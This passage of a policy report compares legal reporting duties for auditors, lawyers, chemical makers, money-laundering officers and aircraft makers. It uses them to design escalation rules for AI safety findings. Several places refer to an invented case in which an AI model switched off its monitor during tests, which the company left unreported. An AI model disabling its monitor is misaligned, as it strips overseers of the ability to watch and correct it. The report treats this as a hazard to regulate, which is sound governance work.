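According to FindLaw's *SEC Implements Attorney Conduct Rules*, a lawyer must act on evidence of a material violation of federal or state law, or a material breach of fiduciary duty. Fiduciary duties include the oversight duties that Delaware places on directors and officers. If one of these lawyers learned that an executive had knowingly hidden a grave safety finding from the board, the rule might therefore require the lawyer to act.

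The lawyer normally starts with the company's chief legal officer. Under the SEC's *Implementation of Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys* (2003), if that officer does not respond appropriately, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee of outside directors or the full board. A junior lawyer can meet the duty by telling a supervising lawyer, who then becomes responsible for taking the matter further, a duty the team lead in the invented company did not have.

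Lawyers must escalate only as far as the board, so a warning can lawfully stop there if the directors side with management. A lawyer may tell the SEC without the client's consent in some situations, for example to prevent a violation likely to cause investors substantial financial injury, but does not have to. In 2002 the SEC proposed a "noisy withdrawal" rule, which would have required an outside lawyer who got no proper response to a serious, continuing violation to resign and tell the SEC. Lawyers' groups objected, and the SEC never adopted the rule.

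State professional rules for lawyers also permit some disclosures. The American Bar Association writes model rules that each state can adopt or change. GlobalCapital's *Derivatives, Issuers & Counsel* reports that the association amended these rules in August 2003 to let lawyers reveal a client's confidences to prevent a financial crime or fraud. The model rules already let lawyers reveal confidences to prevent "reasonably certain" death or serious injury. Few warnings about AI would meet that test, because the harm they describe is usually possible rather than reasonably certain.

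### What legal privilege protects

The two professions have different duties in large part because of legal privilege, which lets a client refuse to hand over confidential communications made to get legal advice from a lawyer. Its defenders argue that executives who expected their lawyers to report them would stop asking whether their plans were legal, and would break the law more often. Auditors cannot offer the same secrecy. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court refused to shield an auditor's working papers from the tax authorities, because an auditor of public companies owes its loyalty to the investing public.

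Attorney-client privilege could still help a company hide a severe-risk report. If the head of research had asked the company's lawyers to commission the evaluator's tests, and she had addressed her two pages to them, a regulator might not be able to get the document. But in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that privilege protects what employees tell the company's lawyers, not the facts themselves. The regulator could still ask the evaluator whether the model had switched off its monitor, and demand the logs.

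An escalation rule for AI should therefore require companies to report the event, whatever document describes it. The privilege also belongs to the company, so it gives a manager no good reason to keep a report from the company's directors.

### The audit committee's complaint channel

Section 10A also requires the audit committee of every listed company to set up procedures for receiving, keeping and dealing with complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to submit concerns confidentially and anonymously. The SEC enforces this through the stock exchanges, which must give a company that does not comply a chance to correct the fault, and refuse to list it if it doesn't. Losing its listing would hurt a company far more than any fine in SB 53.

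The committee is also harder for managers to control than most recipients of complaints. Its members must be directors who take no consulting fees from the company and have no other affiliation with it. They can hire their own lawyers and advisers, and the company must pay for them. SB 53, by contrast, lets managers run the channel and brief the directors once a quarter.

But Section 10A does not require the committee to read each complaint itself, and it sets no deadline for dealing with complaints. It also covers a narrow range of subjects. The evaluator could not use this channel to report an unmonitored coding agent unless she could fairly call the lack of monitoring a weakness in accounting controls, for example because the agent had been changing the company's billing software. A listed AI company could easily remove this limit by letting the same committee, or a safety committee with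 the same powers, take complaints about dangerous models.

### The ban on impeding contact with the SEC

SEC Rule 21F-17, adopted in 2011, forbids anyone to impede a person from going directly to SEC staff, rather than through the company, about a possible breach of securities law. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement can break the rule, and the SEC does not have to show that the threat stopped anyone from reporting. *Key Takeaways from the SEC's Latest Enforcement Sweep*, a note by the law firm Jenner & Block, warns that the SEC reads the rule broadly and that companies can break it unintentionally.

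Several cases show how far the rule reaches:

- In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000. It had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could lose their jobs for discussing the matter without its lawyers' approval. The SEC knew of nobody whom the statement had actually stopped.
- In 2023 Monolith Resources, a private energy company, paid $225,000 because its severance agreements made departing staff give up any SEC whistleblower award.
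- In January 2024 a JPMorgan subsidiary paid $18 million for asking some clients who received settlements to sign agreements that barred them from contacting the SEC on their own initiative.
- In September 2024 seven listed companies together paid more than $3 million over similar terms in their employees' agreements.

In July 2024 whistleblowers accused OpenAI of breaking the same rule. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a formal complaint and a 1 July letter to SEC chair Gary Gensler, alleging that the company had illegally restricted staff from speaking about the risks of its technology. According to Compliance Week, the letter alleged that the agreements required employees to waive whistleblower awards and to tell OpenAI about any contact with regulators. Having to tell an employer strongly deters staff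 from contacting regulators, even if the agreement formally allows it.

OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' rights, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork. Senator Grassley, who later introduced the AI whistleblower bill, asked the company for its revised agreements, how many employees had sought permission to speak to federal authorities, and details of any SEC investigations since 2023 (Grassley, 2024).

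The SEC does not appear to have taken any public action against OpenAI over the agreements. It rarely announces investigations that end without charges, so the lack of an announcement does not mean that it cleared the company. The Monolith case, which also involved a private company and one of the same terms, suggests that the complaint was plausible, although a similar fine would have meant little to OpenAI.

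The rule also covers only communications about securities law, a gap that matters more for AI than for finance. If OpenAI had told investors that it closely monitored its models in tests, the two employees who warned executives about poor monitoring could have reported a possibly misleading statement to the SEC. If OpenAI had told investors nothing about monitoring, the rule might not have protected a call to the SEC and would not have protected a call to a safety regulator. A broader rule would forbid companies from impeding contact with any public authority about a serious danger.

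### Leaving disclosure to the company's view of investors

Most of what listed companies tell the public depends on their own judgement of materiality. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. For an uncertain event, a company should consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be. A small chance of a catastrophe could therefore be material in principle, but managers make the first assessment.

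The SEC's 2023 rule on cyberattacks requires a listed company to publicly report a material attack within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. The company must not delay that decision unreasonably. No equivalent US rule covers AI incidents.

*The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) measures what this leaves out. The study matched 307 incidents from 2019 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based on media reports, to 21 US-listed companies. It then searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports for the 12 months after each incident.

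| Most specific thing the filings contained | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| A legal consequence, such as a lawsuit or investigation, without a clear account of the incident | 3 |
| General language about the same kind of technology or harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

The seven disclosed incidents mostly involved large losses or legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported about $304 million in charges from closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, its driverless-car company. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI led to a specific disclosure.

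The study does not show that any company broke the law, since many of the incidents were probably immaterial and some were already public. Chincholikar and Chawla did not search press releases, company websites or calls with investors. Their database cannot contain incidents that companies kept secret, which are the ones an escalation rule is meant to catch. They excluded private companies, and four companies account for more than three-quarters of the sample. The middle category is unreliable because a second reviewer disagreed about all three incidents in it, so the total could be five instead of seven, which would not change the result much.

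A larger study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), found much the same. It compared 1,901 incidents with companies' filings before and after each one. The companies reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%), but general warnings became much more common. In 2022, 68% of incidents involved a type of risk that the company's filings did not mention before or after the incident, and by the first half of 2026 that share had fallen to 26%. The two studies share a database, so they are not fully independent. AI models classified the incidents and filings, and humans checked only samples. The study also had to leave out OpenAI, which it links to more incidents than any company in its data except Alphabet.

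Companies have therefore become more willing to disclose that AI could go wrong, but they still rarely disclose actual failures. The problem is worse for severe-risk reports, because a near miss causes no loss to record in the accounts. The invented company would almost certainly have left the forty-minute monitoring gap out of its filings.

Congress can write fixed reporting triggers into securities law. Since 2010, companies that operate mines in the United States have had to report certain safety violations in their filings, whether or not investors would consider them material. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research finding that injuries fell afterwards. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the SEC specify which AI incidents are material. Its examples include systematic model failures, major outages and the loss of an essential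 outside model. That would leave companies less room for judgement, but most of these examples are commercial problems. A list meant to catch severe risks would have to include cases where a model evades monitoring, even if customers notice nothing.

### What an AI safety auditor would need

Some AI companies voluntarily let outside evaluators work inside them, and Illinois will require annual audits of large developers. Neither arrangement is as strong as Section 10A. To copy Section 10A, a law would have to give AI safety auditors several things that financial auditors already have.

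The law would have to define what the auditor must report. A financial auditor can compare a company's conduct with the law, but no similar set of rules defines an unsafe model. Capability thresholds are too vague, as the dispute between METR and Anthropic showed, so the law would need a short list of events, such as a model disabling its monitor or the company giving a regulator false information about its tests. The law could also copy Section 10A's two levels of reporting. Any listed event would go to the board's safety committee, and only a serious one that the company had failed to contain would go to the regulator.

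Independence would be harder to arrange, because in both fields the company pays the auditor. Section 10A reduces this conflict by making the audit committee, not management, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing the audit firm. It also bars the firm from selling the company other services, such as bookkeeping and management. The firm must replace the partner in charge of the audit after five years. It cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit at the firm within the past year. An AI law could adopt most of these rules. Few organisations can test frontier models, so requiring frequent changes of auditor would be impractical, but changing the person in charge would be manageable.

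Section 10A protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what it tells the SEC. An AI auditor would need wider protection, because its report might reveal how a model works and the company could sue over trade secrets or a confidentiality agreement. A 2016 federal law already protects individuals who disclose trade secrets to the government in confidence to report a suspected violation of law. That law might not help an auditor who reported a danger when no law had been broken. The wider protection should also cover reports to the board, since most findings would be reported only to the board.

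An AI version of the rule would also need a regulator able to receive the report. Section 10A notices are not public. They go to the SEC's chief accountant, who passes them to enforcement staff with power to investigate. The EU's AI Office is the closest equivalent for AI, since California's emergency office has much weaker powers. An AI regulator would have to move faster than the SEC usually does, because a fraud investigation can take years and an AI launch may be days away.

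With all this in place, the invented case could have gone differently. Suppose an auditor learned of the monitoring gap on Monday the 9th. The auditor would have told management and the safety committee, and might have given them a week to fix it. If they hadn't fixed it by the 16th, the auditor would have reported to the full board. The company's notice to the regulator would have been due on the 17th and the auditor's own report on the 18th, two days before the launch. Those two days would have helped only if the regulator could delay the launch.

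The auditor would also need the power to withhold something the developer needs. A listed company needs an auditor's opinion on its annual accounts and must publicly report its auditor's resignation, so losing an auditor is damaging and embarrassing. An AI developer that could launch without its auditor's approval would lose little by ignoring the auditor until the report reached the regulator.

Finally, the auditor would need a way to learn of reports that managers do not pass on. Section 10A covers information that the auditor detects itself or "otherwise becomes aware of". If an AI rule used the same wording, the evaluator could have sent her two pages straight to the auditor, who would have been legally required to follow them up.

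## Chemical and money-laundering law: duties placed on named people

Section 10A relies on an outside auditor to take concerns above management. US chemical law instead requires both the company and its individual employees to report, and British money-laundering law makes one named person in each firm decide whether to tell the authorities. In both fields the first evidence of danger is usually incomplete, as it often is with AI.

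### What section 8(e) requires

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 governs industrial chemicals in the United States. Under Section 8(e), anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that it presents a substantial risk of injury to health or the environment. They are exempt if they know the EPA already has the information. The EPA Alumni Association's *Toxic Substances* traces the rule to a concern that manufacturers had been slow to disclose dangers, such as the rare liver cancer that vinyl chloride caused in workers.

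The duty to report applies well before a risk is proven. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) explains that reasonable support for a conclusion usually comes before the conclusion itself, so preliminary data can be enough. A company has to consider how serious the effect is and how likely it is to occur, but not the chemical's economic benefits. The more serious the effect, the less the company may rely on low exposure as a reason not to report. If a chemical causes cancer or birth defects in animals, the company should consider reporting this immediately, even if the chemical is still in development and the company believes nobody is exposed to it.

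The team lead at the invented AI company thought three runs in twenty were weak evidence. Under a rule like section 8(e), he would have had to ask whether those runs reasonably supported the conclusion that the model was dangerous, and they probably did. The rule would not have let him weigh the launch date against that evidence.

The EPA (2003) policy statement allows 30 calendar days for a report, up from 15 working days in the original 1978 version. Companies must telephone as soon as they know of an emergency, such as a dangerous spill. For other reports, the time limit starts when any employee "capable of appreciating the significance" of the information obtains it. California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice don't specify whose knowledge starts the time limit. Under the EPA's approach, the invented company's time limit would have started on the 6th, when the evaluator found the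 monitoring gap, but it would still have ended about two weeks after the launch.

### How an employee's duty passes to the company

Under the policy statement, employees who can appreciate the significance of a finding have a personal duty to report it to the EPA. A company can relieve them of this duty by setting up an internal procedure, publicising it to staff and actually using it. The procedure must do at least four things:

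- specify what information staff must report
- explain how to prepare a report and which company official should receive it
- state the federal penalties for failing to report
- promptly tell the author in writing what the company did with the report, including whether it went to the EPA

If the company decides not to send the report, it must also tell the author that the law protects her right to go to the EPA herself. SB 53 requires monthly updates to employees who use the internal reporting channel, but it does not require the company to remind them where else they can report when an update is unfavorable.

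An employee who reports through a proper company procedure has done her duty. If the company has no such procedure, her duty continues until the EPA has the information, even if she has told her boss. In either case, the officials in charge of the company's reporting remain personally liable.

This gives the company a reason to build a working channel, because otherwise every scientist who finds a danger has a legal reason to contact the regulator directly. It also makes a report harder to ignore quietly. In the invented company, the evaluator would have expected a written answer and would have realized something was wrong when none came.

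EPA's *Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(e)* confirms that the duty to report is binding but the guidance is not, so a court could disagree with the agency about when an employee's duty ends. "Promptly" also has no fixed meaning. An AI law should put the four conditions in the statute and set a deadline for the written answer, perhaps five working days.

### What DuPont knew about PFOA

The EPA's largest case under section 8(e) concerned DuPont and PFOA, a synthetic chemical that the company had used since 1951 to make Teflon products near Parkersburg, West Virginia. *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure* (Nakayama, 2005) sets out the EPA's case, and the amended complaint attached to it adds detail. DuPont settled "without any admission of liability", according to ENR, so the following chronology is the EPA's account, not a court's findings.

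| Date | What DuPont learned or did |
|---|---|
| March 1981 | Its supplier, 3M, warned of eye damage in the young of rats exposed to PFOA; later studies did not reproduce this |
| 1981 | It tested pregnant employees' blood and found PFOA in one umbilical cord, evidence that the chemical passes from mother to fetus in humans |
| March 1982 | It told the EPA that PFOA crossed the placenta in rats, but did not mention the human result |
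| 1984–1991 | It repeatedly found PFOA in local drinking water, at up to 3.9 parts per billion |
| June 1991 | It set its own safety guideline for drinking water at 1 part per billion |
| June 1997 | It answered an EPA request for known toxicological information and left out the 1981 result |
| January 2000 | One of its lawyers told General Electric that DuPont had considered whether to report PFOA in the environment and decided that it need not |
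| March 2001 | Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont over contaminated water, sent the EPA the company's documents |

DuPont's main defence on the 1981 result was that it merely confirmed rat data the EPA already had. The EPA replied that it had no other human evidence of PFOA passing from mother to fetus. The EPA's argument is stronger, because a chemical can behave very differently in rats and people. But DuPont's defence shows how a company can use a flexible trigger to justify silence by deciding that a finding adds nothing new.

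The drinking-water results are harder to excuse. DuPont had defined a level it expected to be harmless, and it measured nearly four times that level in tap water. Its lawyer's letter of January 2000 also shows that the company stayed silent after considering whether to report and deciding in its own favour.

The EPA learned of the 1981 result almost twenty years late, and only because DuPont had to give its documents to the other side in a lawsuit. Throughout that time, employees could have reported the findings themselves under Section 8(e), but there is no sign that any did. A right to contact a regulator helps only if the people who see the data know that their employer has not reported it.

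### The 2005 settlement

DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on two projects, one to study whether its products break down into PFOA and one to make school chemistry lessons safer. EPA (2005) called the penalty the largest it had obtained in an administrative case under an environmental law. Seven of the eight alleged violations were of section 8(e).

The theoretical maximum was far higher. For the 1981 result alone, the EPA counted every day from 15 June 1981 to 6 March 2001, at a daily rate that rose in 1997:

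(5,709 × $25,000) + (1,495 × $27,500) = $183,837,500.

The actual penalty was 5.6% of that sum. Nakayama, who led the EPA's enforcement office, explained that a judge might have reduced the maximum drastically. If the judge had found that the silence did not directly disrupt the EPA's work, the agency's penalty policy would have divided the maximum by 30, leaving about $6.1 million. If the judge had counted only the five years before the complaint, the maximum would have been about $16.6 million.

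Given those risks, the settlement was reasonable for the EPA, but it was also cheap for DuPont. Even if the whole penalty had been for withholding the 1981 result, it would have come to about $1,400 for each day the company withheld it. The EPA's case named only the company, so no employee or executive paid anything for breaching the personal duty.

Nakayama reported that companies sent significantly more section 8(e) reports after the EPA filed its first complaint in 2004. He was defending his own settlement, but the increase is plausible because the largest penalty under section 8(e) until then had been $1 million.

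### What emerged under capped penalties

That $1 million figure came from an offer the EPA made in 1991. The agency had found that some companies were wrongly discounting serious findings after assessing the overall evidence themselves. Companies complained that high penalties discouraged them from searching old files, since anything they found could bring a fine for late reporting.

Under the Compliance Audit Program, a company could search its files and pay a fixed penalty of $15,000 for each late study that involved effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. In return, it had to accept that each study it submitted was a violation and give up its right to a hearing. The EPA could still seek full penalties for a reportable study that the company found and chose not to submit. EPA (1991) also offered extensions to companies with many records and urged them to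 send in studies as they found them.

Companies submitted more than 10,000 studies, by the usual estimate. The EPA Alumni Association puts all substantial-risk submissions since 1977 at over 20,000, so this programme may account for about half of them. Nakayama notes that several companies paid the full $1 million. Each must have submitted at least 67 late studies to reach that limit, or at least 167 if none involved humans.

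This is strong evidence that many companies had complied poorly since 1977, though the total probably exaggerates the problem. Once a company had reached the penalty limit, submitting another study added nothing to what it owed, while holding one back risked a full penalty. Its lawyers therefore had good reason to send in anything doubtful. But even if only one study in ten was reportable, the EPA had missed more than 1,000 warnings.

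DuPont took part in the programme and settled in 1996, but the EPA did not receive the 1981 result for another five years. The EPA also dropped a planned second phase on environmental contamination, after struggling to define what kinds of contamination companies had to report. Its changing statements about contamination reporting later weakened its case over DuPont's drinking-water tests, because a judge could not tell which violations the agency had agreed to overlook.

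A later case suggests some companies still had unreported findings. After the EPA filed a complaint against Hewlett-Packard in 1998, the company agreed to audit its other sites, with total penalties for the audit capped at $600,000, and submitted nine substantial-risk reports. According to EPA's *TSCA Enforcement Environmental Results*, each report could have led to a million-dollar case without the cap.

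An AI regulator could make a similar offer when a reporting duty first takes effect, covering past incidents and near misses. It would be a one-time chance to report them late, whereas the safe harbours that GovAI and others have proposed would cover prompt reports. The terms would have to be clear, and the offer should exclude anyone who had deliberately hidden a danger.

### The nominated officer in British law

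Money laundering means handling the proceeds of crime, often to hide where they came from. The UK's Proceeds of Crime Act 2002 makes failing to report it a crime in some circumstances. The strictest rules cover the regulated sector, which includes banks, casinos, estate agents, accountants and many lawyers. Firms in this sector must normally appoint a nominated officer to receive reports from staff and decide whether to pass them to the National Crime Agency (NCA).

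| Section | Who must report | When | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 330 | Anyone working in the regulated sector | They know or suspect that another person is laundering money, or have reasonable grounds to | The nominated officer or the NCA |
| 331 | A nominated officer in the regulated sector | A staff report gives the officer such knowledge, suspicion or grounds | The NCA |
| 332 | A nominated officer elsewhere | A staff report leads the officer to know or suspect it | The NCA |

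All three must report as soon as practicable, and failing to do so carries a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The threshold for suspicion is low. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal described it as a possibility that is "more than fanciful", although a vague feeling of unease is not enough. Since 2021, Crown Prosecution Service guidance has allowed prosecutors to charge someone under section 330 for not reporting a reasonable suspicion, even when they cannot prove that any laundering took place.

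The law also specifies who must receive the report, so a bank clerk who tells only her line manager has not met her duty unless the manager is the nominated officer. Under a similar rule, the evaluator in the invented company would have sent her two pages to the officer, and the team lead could not have held them back.

### Whether managers may overrule the officer

Under the Money Laundering Regulations 2017, a firm's nominated officer must consider each staff report in light of the information available to the firm and decide whether it gives grounds for suspicion. Managers may not make that decision for the officer. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks' conduct, requires the firms it covers to give their money-laundering reporting officer, who is usually also the nominated officer, enough authority, independence, resources and information to do the job.

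The Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, a body of financial trade associations whose guidance the Treasury approves, says staff may consult a line manager before reporting to the officer, but firms must not use this to stop a report from someone who has stated a suspicion. The employee remains responsible for deciding whether to report and must not leave that decision to colleagues. The guidance also favours having as few people as possible between the employee and the officer.

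An order from the chief executive would therefore be a poor defence for an officer who kept quiet. Managers still have indirect influence, because they choose the officer, set the budget and can make the job unpleasant. The FCA approves the people who take this role at banks, which limits that influence but does not remove it.

The Act can also delay a transaction. If a firm wants to make a deal that might involve criminal property, its officer can ask the NCA for consent. The NCA has seven working days to refuse, and if it doesn't reply in that time, consent is assumed. A refusal stops the deal for up to 31 more days. If a similar rule had applied in the invented case and the officer had asked for consent on Monday the 9th, the company could not have launched until the regulator answered or the waiting period ended on the 18th. A refusal before then would have stopped the launch on the 20th.

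### Over-reporting

A nominated officer may go to prison for failing to report but rarely suffers for reporting too much. The NCA received about 872,000 suspicious activity reports in the year to March 2024. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, concluded in 2019 that confusion about the law and the threat of personal prosecution encouraged defensive reports of little value. It still recommended keeping suspicion as the threshold for reporting, with better guidance on how to apply it.

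US institutions filed about 4.6 million such reports in the 2023 financial year. The rate in each country was between 12 and 14 reports per thousand residents, although US law places the main duty on the institution and not on a named officer. Personal liability is therefore unlikely to be the only cause of the high numbers. A low reporting threshold and heavy penalties for companies probably have much the same effect.

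How useful these reports are is disputed. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large US banks, reported that at the median bank in its survey only about 4% of reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement. The GAO, which also reviewed Section 10A, surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and found in 2020 that more than 72% of their staff had used bank reports to investigate money laundering. Investigators can search the database without contacting the bank, so the 4% figure understates how often reports are useful, though a report that turns up in a search may still have added little.

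Chemical companies have sent the EPA an average of a few hundred substantial-risk reports a year, far fewer than banks file. The number of AI reports would probably be closer to the chemical figure, because few companies build frontier models. The EPA estimated in 2003 that a first report took 27 hours to prepare. At that rate, an AI company filing 20 a year would spend 540 hours on them, less than a third of one employee's working time. The greater danger is that a frightened officer would forward every alert from the company's automatic monitors.

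### Scapegoating the named officer

Naming one person can let everyone else avoid blame. If a bank's board refuses to pay for enough staff and the officer misses a suspicious customer as a result, the board can blame the officer, who signed the file.

Regulators do punish these officers. In 2016 the FCA fined Sonali Bank's UK business £3.25 million for weak controls against money laundering. It also fined the bank's former reporting officer, Steven Smith, £17,900 and barred him from similar roles. In 2017 Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the US money-transfer company MoneyGram, agreed to pay $250,000 and accept a three-year ban from compliance work at such companies. The government had accused him of failing to ensure that MoneyGram filed reports and dropped agents suspected of fraud. MoneyGram itself had forfeited $100 million in 2012.

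The companies paid far more than the officers, so these cases do not show companies escaping penalties by blaming one person. But a company can recover from a fine more easily than an officer can recover from losing a career. Good candidates may refuse the job, or demand so much protection that they become too cautious to exercise judgement.

Section 8(e) spreads responsibility more widely, at least on paper, because every official with authority over the company's reporting remains personally liable. An AI law could combine the two approaches. The officer would be responsible for deciding whether to report, the directors for giving the officer enough staff and access, and managers for any evidence they withheld from the officer. If the board refused the officer's written request for more staff, that record should protect the officer.

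### Self-incrimination

A duty to report can also force people to provide evidence against themselves. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets an individual refuse to do this in a criminal matter, but in *Hale v. Henkel* (1906) the Supreme Court denied corporations the same right. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), it held that an employee who keeps a company's records must hand them over even if they incriminate him, although prosecutors may not tell a jury that he produced them. A US law can therefore require an AI company to report its own failures, but an engineer may have a right not to describe her own crimes.

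English law lets companies claim a privilege against self-incrimination, but Parliament can limit it. In *R v Hertfordshire County Council, ex parte Green Environmental Industries* (2000), a case about illegally stored clinical waste, the House of Lords held that a company had to answer an environmental regulator's questions even if the answers might incriminate it. A trial judge could later decide whether it would be fair to use those answers. The EU's highest court, however, held in *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, that a company must supply facts and documents but need not give answers that admit a breach. An AI incident form should therefore ask what the model did and when, but not whether the company broke the law.

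The UK's main reporting offences partly avoid this problem because they concern laundering by "another person". The problem is worse under section 8(e), where an employee who has missed the deadline reveals her own violation by reporting late, so each day of silence gives her another reason to stay silent. The 1991 programme reduced that pressure for companies by fixing the penalty for a late report. Individual employees need stronger protection. An AI law could bar prosecutors from using an employee's own report against her, even if it was late, unless she had knowingly lied in it.

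### Adapting these duties to uncertain AI evidence

Toxicologists have established ways to compare tumour counts in treated and untreated rats, but AI evaluators have fewer agreed methods. A model may misbehave in three runs out of twenty and then stop after a small change to its instructions, and two competent experts may disagree about what this means. If an AI law simply copied the term "substantial risk", managers could explain away a finding even more easily than DuPont could.

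Separate thresholds for reporting to the named officer and to the regulator would help. An employee should have to send the officer any finding that gives her reasonable grounds to suspect a severe danger, as a bank clerk does with suspected money laundering. The officer should have to send the regulator any event on a fixed short list, and could apply the section 8(e) test of reasonable support to everything else. The regulator would then receive far fewer doubtful reports than the officer.

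A rule for AI risk reports could adopt, with little change, the EPA's starting point for the time limit, its written answer to authors and the British officer's independence from managers. The 30-day limit would have to shrink to about three days for urgent findings.

Threatening officers with prison for failing to suspect what they should have suspected would work badly at AI companies. Banks have decades of experience with common laundering methods, which gives courts some basis for judging what an officer should have noticed. AI companies do not yet have comparable standards. Criminal penalties should therefore be limited to people who knowingly withhold, alter or destroy a report. An honest mistake about weak evidence should lead at most to a fine for the company.

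## Boeing and the ban on interfering with safety staff

Like British money-laundering law, US aviation law relies on company employees whose managers are not supposed to interfere with their judgement. About 1,500 people paid by Boeing have checked its aircraft on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Since the end of 2020, federal law has banned supervisors at makers of large aircraft from interfering with this work. No US law on AI bans supervisors from interfering with an evaluator who is still deciding what she has found.

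### How delegated certification works

A manufacturer cannot sell a new aircraft design in the United States until the FAA certifies that it meets safety standards. The FAA has too few staff to check everything itself, so it authorises some manufacturers to run a unit of employees who do part of the checking. The FAA calls this arrangement Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). It has given the people in these units several titles, so they are called "delegated employees" here.

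The arrangement has advantages, since a company's own engineers usually know its aircraft best. Aviation authorities around the world delegate work in the same way. US airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) argues that this record made Boeing and the FAA complacent.

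The FAA at first delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before certifying the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91. A later review found that the FAA office overseeing Boeing had 24 engineers, or about one for every 60 employees doing delegated work.

### Warnings that stopped inside Boeing

Both 737 MAX crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots. It relied on one sensor at a time, and in each crash that sensor gave false readings.

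In December 2015 a delegated employee asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could affect MCAS. Three months later Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. He told the committee he had not known at the time that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. In June 2016, after a test flight, a delegated employee raised concerns about both problems, but colleagues, particularly test pilots, discounted them. When another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, a colleague replied, "I don't think this is safety". The delegated employee did not tell the FAA, and the aircraft entered service in 2017 without an adequate fix.

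These exchanges look more like honest technical disagreement than suppression, since the committee describes unpersuaded colleagues, not managers who ordered anyone to keep quiet. But the people who were wrong also decided how far to escalate the concern, as with the Challenger warning.

In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to react when MCAS activated wrongly, and he called the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Boeing cited the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four delegated employees knew of it. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing said it had not been required to share those documents.

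Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory in Renton, Washington, was not a delegated employee, and he pressed his concerns much harder. In June 2018 he emailed the head of the 737 programme to say that exhausted workers and schedule pressure were putting safety at risk. When they met five weeks later, Pierson said that the military would stop production in such conditions. By Pierson's account, the programme head replied that the military is not a profit-making organisation. Boeing did not slow the production line, and Pierson retired in August.

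After the first crash, in October, he wrote to the chief executive, discussed his concerns with a company lawyer and, on 19 February 2019, wrote to every member of the board. He asked the directors to pass his concerns to the FAA and the accident investigators. He received no reply, and the second crash came 19 days after his letter. He then wrote to the FAA three times. The agency took five months to arrange an interview, and did so only after members of Congress complained publicly.

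The committee found no evidence that the factory's problems caused either crash, so a quick reply from the board might not have saved anyone. Pierson's experience is still a warning about second reporting routes, because his letter reached the directors but no law required them to answer it or forward it. Shareholders sued over the directors' safety oversight only after both crashes.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and both Boeing and the FAA maintained that the certification had complied with the rules. The report accepts that delegated employees sometimes broke no rule by staying silent. This strengthens its argument for a duty to disclose, because people could follow the old rules and still not tell the FAA about a catastrophic test result.

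### What delegated employees said about pressure

In November 2016 Boeing surveyed its delegated employees, and a whistleblower later gave the results to the committee. More than 520 people took part.

- 39% believed that they had experienced undue pressure.
- Of those, 80% had experienced it in more than one situation.
- 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.
- 97% understood how to report it, according to Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive.

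People who have felt pressure may be more likely to answer such a survey, so the true share could be lower than 39%. But 39% of the 520 respondents is about 200 people. If the unit had about 1,500 members in 2016, as it did later, at least 13% of them felt undue pressure even if nobody who skipped the survey did.

Although 97% knew how to report pressure, more than a quarter were worried about doing so. This gap matters more than Muilenburg suggested when he cited the 97% to Congress, because better training would have done little for the people who were worried.

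In their comments, the employees cited heavy workloads, tight schedules and the strain of working for both Boeing and the FAA, all of which a company can create without anyone making a threat.

### What the 2020 Act changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The parts most relevant to internal warnings apply mainly to makers of transport category airplanes, which are large passenger and cargo aircraft.

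| Subject | What the law now requires |
|---|---|
| Choosing delegated employees | The FAA must approve each person selected since January 2022 |
| Interference | Supervisors must not interfere with a delegated employee's work for the FAA |
| Reports of interference | The employee must promptly tell a designated company office, which must investigate and send the results to the FAA |
| Direct access | Neither the company nor the FAA may forbid delegated employees and FAA staff to contact each other |
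| Safety-critical information | The company must give the FAA specified facts about the aircraft and update them when it learns something new |

The rule on reports of interference is itself an escalation rule. According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises federal law, the company's office must send the FAA its findings in the form and at the time the agency sets. The company still investigates itself, but it may not close a complaint without telling the FAA.

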